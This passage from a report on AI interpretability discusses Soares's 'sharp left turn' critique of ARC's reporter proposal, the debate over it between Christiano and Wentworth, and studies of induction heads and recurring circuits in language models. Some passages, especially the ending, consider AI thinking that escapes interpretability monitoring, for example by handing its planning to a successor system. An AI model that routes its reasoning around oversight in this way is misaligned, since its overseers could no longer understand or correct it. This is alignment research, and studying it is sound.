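Soares made this argument with an analogy to brain scanning, in which tools that decode a mammal's visual cortex fall short once the species invents abstract concepts. He was criticizing ARC's plan to train a second system, the reporter, to reveal what an AI knows. He argued that the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, so the reporter might not keep up. If it did keep up, it would have to be capable enough to understand an alien mind, and people would then need a way to keep the reporter itself honest.

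In 2023 Soares extended the point to theories. Newtonian mechanics passed nearly every test for two centuries, but it fails at speeds close to that of light. For an object of mass m and speed v, the two theories give these kinetic energies:

Newton: ½mv²

Einstein: mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

Newton's formula for kinetic energy gives a figure that is too low by about 2.4 parts in a billion at 17 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Voyager 1 probe. At 90% of the speed of light, the true energy is 3.2 times Newton's figure. Soares noted that the only warnings of this error were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

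Newton's theory was this report's example of principled understanding, so the analogy counts against theory as well as interpretability. Soares accepted this. He was warning that even a good theory of minds might fail on its first critical use. He suggested choosing tasks well within the theory's range, just as putting a satellite into orbit is well within the range of Newton's theory.

Mercury also shows why theory-first researchers care so much about completeness. The astronomer Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He could detect the discrepancy, now put at 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree), only because the theory explained the rest of the motion so precisely. The indirect-object circuit leaves 13% of GPT-2's preference between the names unexplained, and an early warning could easily go unnoticed in a gap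 that size.

### Christiano asks for an example

In a 2022 comment, Christiano replied to Soares that the sharp left turn was too vague to test. He thought he understood MIRI's position better than almost anyone outside MIRI, but he still couldn't tell what kind of thinking was supposed to defeat ARC's method. He wanted critics to describe a specific computation an AI might perform, so that people could ask whether the reporter would stay accurate when the AI faced new situations. ARC did this with examples such as longer chains of logical deduction and learning by trial and error after deployment. Christiano said he found no case that looked fatal when he went through the exercise.

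He also argued that ARC's reporter would change along with the AI, rather than having to decode a fully trained one. If people had a good reporter before one small step of training, they would only need to find a good one after that step. This is a fair answer for abilities that come from training, but abilities from other sources would need a similar argument.

Wentworth objected that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem might be the hard part. If so, researchers who work only on failures they can already describe will keep missing the important one. He recommended looking for bottlenecks that recur across many plans and trying to formalize what they have in common. Christiano answered that he wasn't asking for a formal statement, and that anyone who had noticed a real pattern should be able to give an example. He knew of no alignment plan that overcame all the ordinary problems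 and then failed because of a sharp left turn. Another participant worried that people could search forever for a faithful statement of a difficulty that didn't exist. Wentworth thought the search would expose the mistake, because attempts to formalize a false pattern would tend to fail.

Christiano seems right that a warning that describes no mechanism for failure can't guide research, since it counts equally against every method. But not being able to describe a failure is weak evidence that it won't happen. In 1800 no physicist could have described how Newton's mechanics would fail. Ngo, in the same discussion, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, while Shah thought a sharp left turn was unlikely.

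To settle the matter, Soares would have to describe a kind of thinking on which a previously successful method fails, or preferably build a small system that thinks that way. Christiano would need a method that works on every such example and an argument that it would also work on examples nobody has thought of. Interpretability researchers would have to show that their findings still hold as networks become more capable, and explain why. Wentworth added another requirement, a guarantee that no important or dangerous thinking bypasses the structures the tools can read. Without that guarantee, a circuit could persist in the next model while the important thinking happened elsewhere.

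### Induction heads

Something like this has happened with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, whatever words they contain. This usually takes two attention heads in different layers. The first gives each position a record of the word before it. The second finds a position whose record matches the current word and copies the word there. The mechanism also causes predictable mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

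Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in the ordinary models with more than one layer, during a short period early in training. In the same period, the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text. Before it, they predicted the 500th token (a word or word fragment) in a passage only slightly better than the 50th. Afterwards, they gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads were responsible for most of this ability, which they called in-context learning. They rated their best evidence as follows:

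| Models | That induction heads contribute | That they do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with attention layers only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers too | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence came mainly from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues also tested the mechanism by changing the network's design. A one-layer model normally can't form an induction head, because no earlier layer has recorded which word came before. When they let each position blend in information from the previous one, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement too, and two-layer models showed it earlier, as the mechanism predicted. But they had no ablations for the full-scale models, and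 at most 15 snapshots of each one's training, so they advised caution about extrapolating to much larger models.

They also identified induction heads by what the heads do on repeated random text, so the mechanisms behind that behaviour may differ. In GPT-2 they saw evidence of another mechanism, in which the first head passes along the position where the current word appeared before and the second head looks one place further on. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with very high induction scores in all eight small models it examined. Removing the top head significantly reduced copying in some of them, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. The behaviour therefore generalizes across models better than any one account of how it works or how much it matters.

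### The heads survive but matter less

People also use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Adding this representation to a model's activations can make the model do the task without examples.

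Their 12 models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In the smallest, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, as long as the researchers kept the top function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage, and the difference between the two kinds grew with model size. Earlier ablations had made induction heads look more important partly because some heads do both jobs.

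This doesn't refute everything Olsson and colleagues proposed. They measured how much better models predict later tokens, and Yin and Steinhardt found that, by that measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models. But anyone who expected induction heads to explain how large models learn tasks from examples would have been wrong, even though those models still had the heads.

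A training experiment supports this. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model without rewarding it for predicting any token that an induction head could have copied. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Yet on 34 tasks that required new answers, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. The result shows that a model can learn these tasks without the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had observed. Induction heads may still be necessary, because the model had some weaker ones and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind.

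This is a mild version of what Soares fears. An explanation that worked well in small models became less useful as models got larger and relied on something more abstract. But the change was gradual, and researchers discovered it with ordinary ablations. They could also study the more abstract mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which help models with problems about relations and whose outputs also work like function vectors. However, none of the systems in these studies could have caused a catastrophe before the researchers caught up.

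### Why induction heads keep forming

An explanation of why a structure keeps appearing would give better grounds for expecting it in a new system. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads form. If each training update uses B passages of C tokens, the heads appear after about

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

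tokens of training. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens, and with 512 passages it gives about 407 million. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. Model size made no significant difference, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

This regularity is like Kepler's, and Aoyama and colleagues also investigated its cause. Text repeats itself, so a network that can copy repeated pairs of tokens predicts it better. The heads were weaker when fewer passages contained a repeated pair. They did not form when only 30% of passages contained one, or when passages were 16 tokens or shorter.

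Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues came closer to a derivation in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They studied a simplified two-layer transformer that sees a list of labeled items and must repeat the label of one of them. They assumed that all weights start at zero, that training uses the whole distribution of possible data at every step, and that no direction in the data is special. They proved that, under these assumptions, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large, and together those three form an induction head. When only these three are allowed to change, they always emerge in the same order.

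The theorem doesn't yet explain the formula, and the two conflict on one point. Muşat and colleagues prove that the training time needed grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, doubling the length reduced the number of updates needed by about a third. This is probably because the simplified model gets feedback on only one answer per list, so a longer list just adds more wrong places to look. In ordinary text, a longer passage provides more repetitions to learn from, and the model gets feedback on every token. A theory can therefore be right that a structure will form but wrong about when it forms in settings that don't meet the theory's assumptions.

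### Other circuits and features

The indirect-object circuit has also been found beyond GPT-2. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked it through 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia family of models. The main steps of the algorithm stayed much the same, both during training and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, even as individual heads joined and left the circuit. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, one head began working as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, while other heads compensated. The smallest model with the circuit didn't use one type of head that the others did, and heads that had hurt performance in GPT-2 helped in Pythia.

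*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "weak universality" for a recurring algorithm and "strong universality" for recurring components. The evidence mostly supports the weak kind. *Test, then Route* (2026) examined how models follow a conditional rule given in the prompt. In Gemma-3-4B, checking the condition and producing the answer happen within two layers of each other. In Qwen3-8B, both their starting points and their peaks are seven layers apart. Each model kept its own layout across all six languages tested. A researcher who knew only the Gemma layout would know roughly what to look for in Qwen but not which layers to look in.

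Features are harder to compare because each model has its own autoencoder and, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out, we don't know in advance which feature in one corresponds to which in the other. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) matched features between Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and found that many of their representations were similar. But the two models belong to the same family and divide text into tokens in the same way, which makes good matches easier to find.

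Components can also recur because the model uses them for many different tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models from three families, including versions trained to follow instructions. For each example, they picked out the 10% of attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most. A median of 88.6% of these also mattered in at least half of the task's other examples. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that most of these components were ones the model uses for everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but a median of only 3.9% of their neurons mattered in at least half of the other examples. The circuits that two standard methods found for the same task also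 overlapped less than the circuits that a single method found for two different tasks.

Later training can rearrange a mechanism while leaving the behaviour intact. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use fewer attention connections while keeping its performance. In the new circuits for the indirect-object task and a year-comparison task, some of the original heads remained, but part of the computation had moved elsewhere. This training was meant to reorganize the network, so ordinary fine-tuning may change less. Even so, a developer couldn't assume that an earlier circuit diagram was still correct just because the model gave the same answers.

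### What recurrence supports

These findings give some reason to expect the same in the next model. If eight out of eight models have induction heads and we started with no opinion about how common they are, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 9/10 chance that the next similar model will have them too. But the rule assumes that the models are independent examples. If they all have induction heads because they share a design and were trained on similar text, they may be closer to one example than eight, and for one example the rule gives only 2/3. The rule gives no estimate for a different kind of system.

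If induction heads form because the data contains repetition and the network can combine information across layers, developers can check whether a new system has both before they train it. They can also predict when this expectation should fail, as it does with very short passages. A theorem could go further by covering every system that meets its assumptions. The theorems on world models do this for capable agents, but they don't show where in a network to look. The induction-head theorem does, but only for a very simple network.

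Even a complete theory of how these circuits form would not meet Wentworth's last requirement, because larger models still formed induction heads but relied on other heads to learn tasks. The theory also wouldn't cover abilities that come from outside training. One participant in the 2022 discussion asked what interpretability researchers should do if a network persuades a more capable system to do its planning, or builds a successor that does most of the thinking. An accurate explanation of the first network would then leave out the system doing that work.
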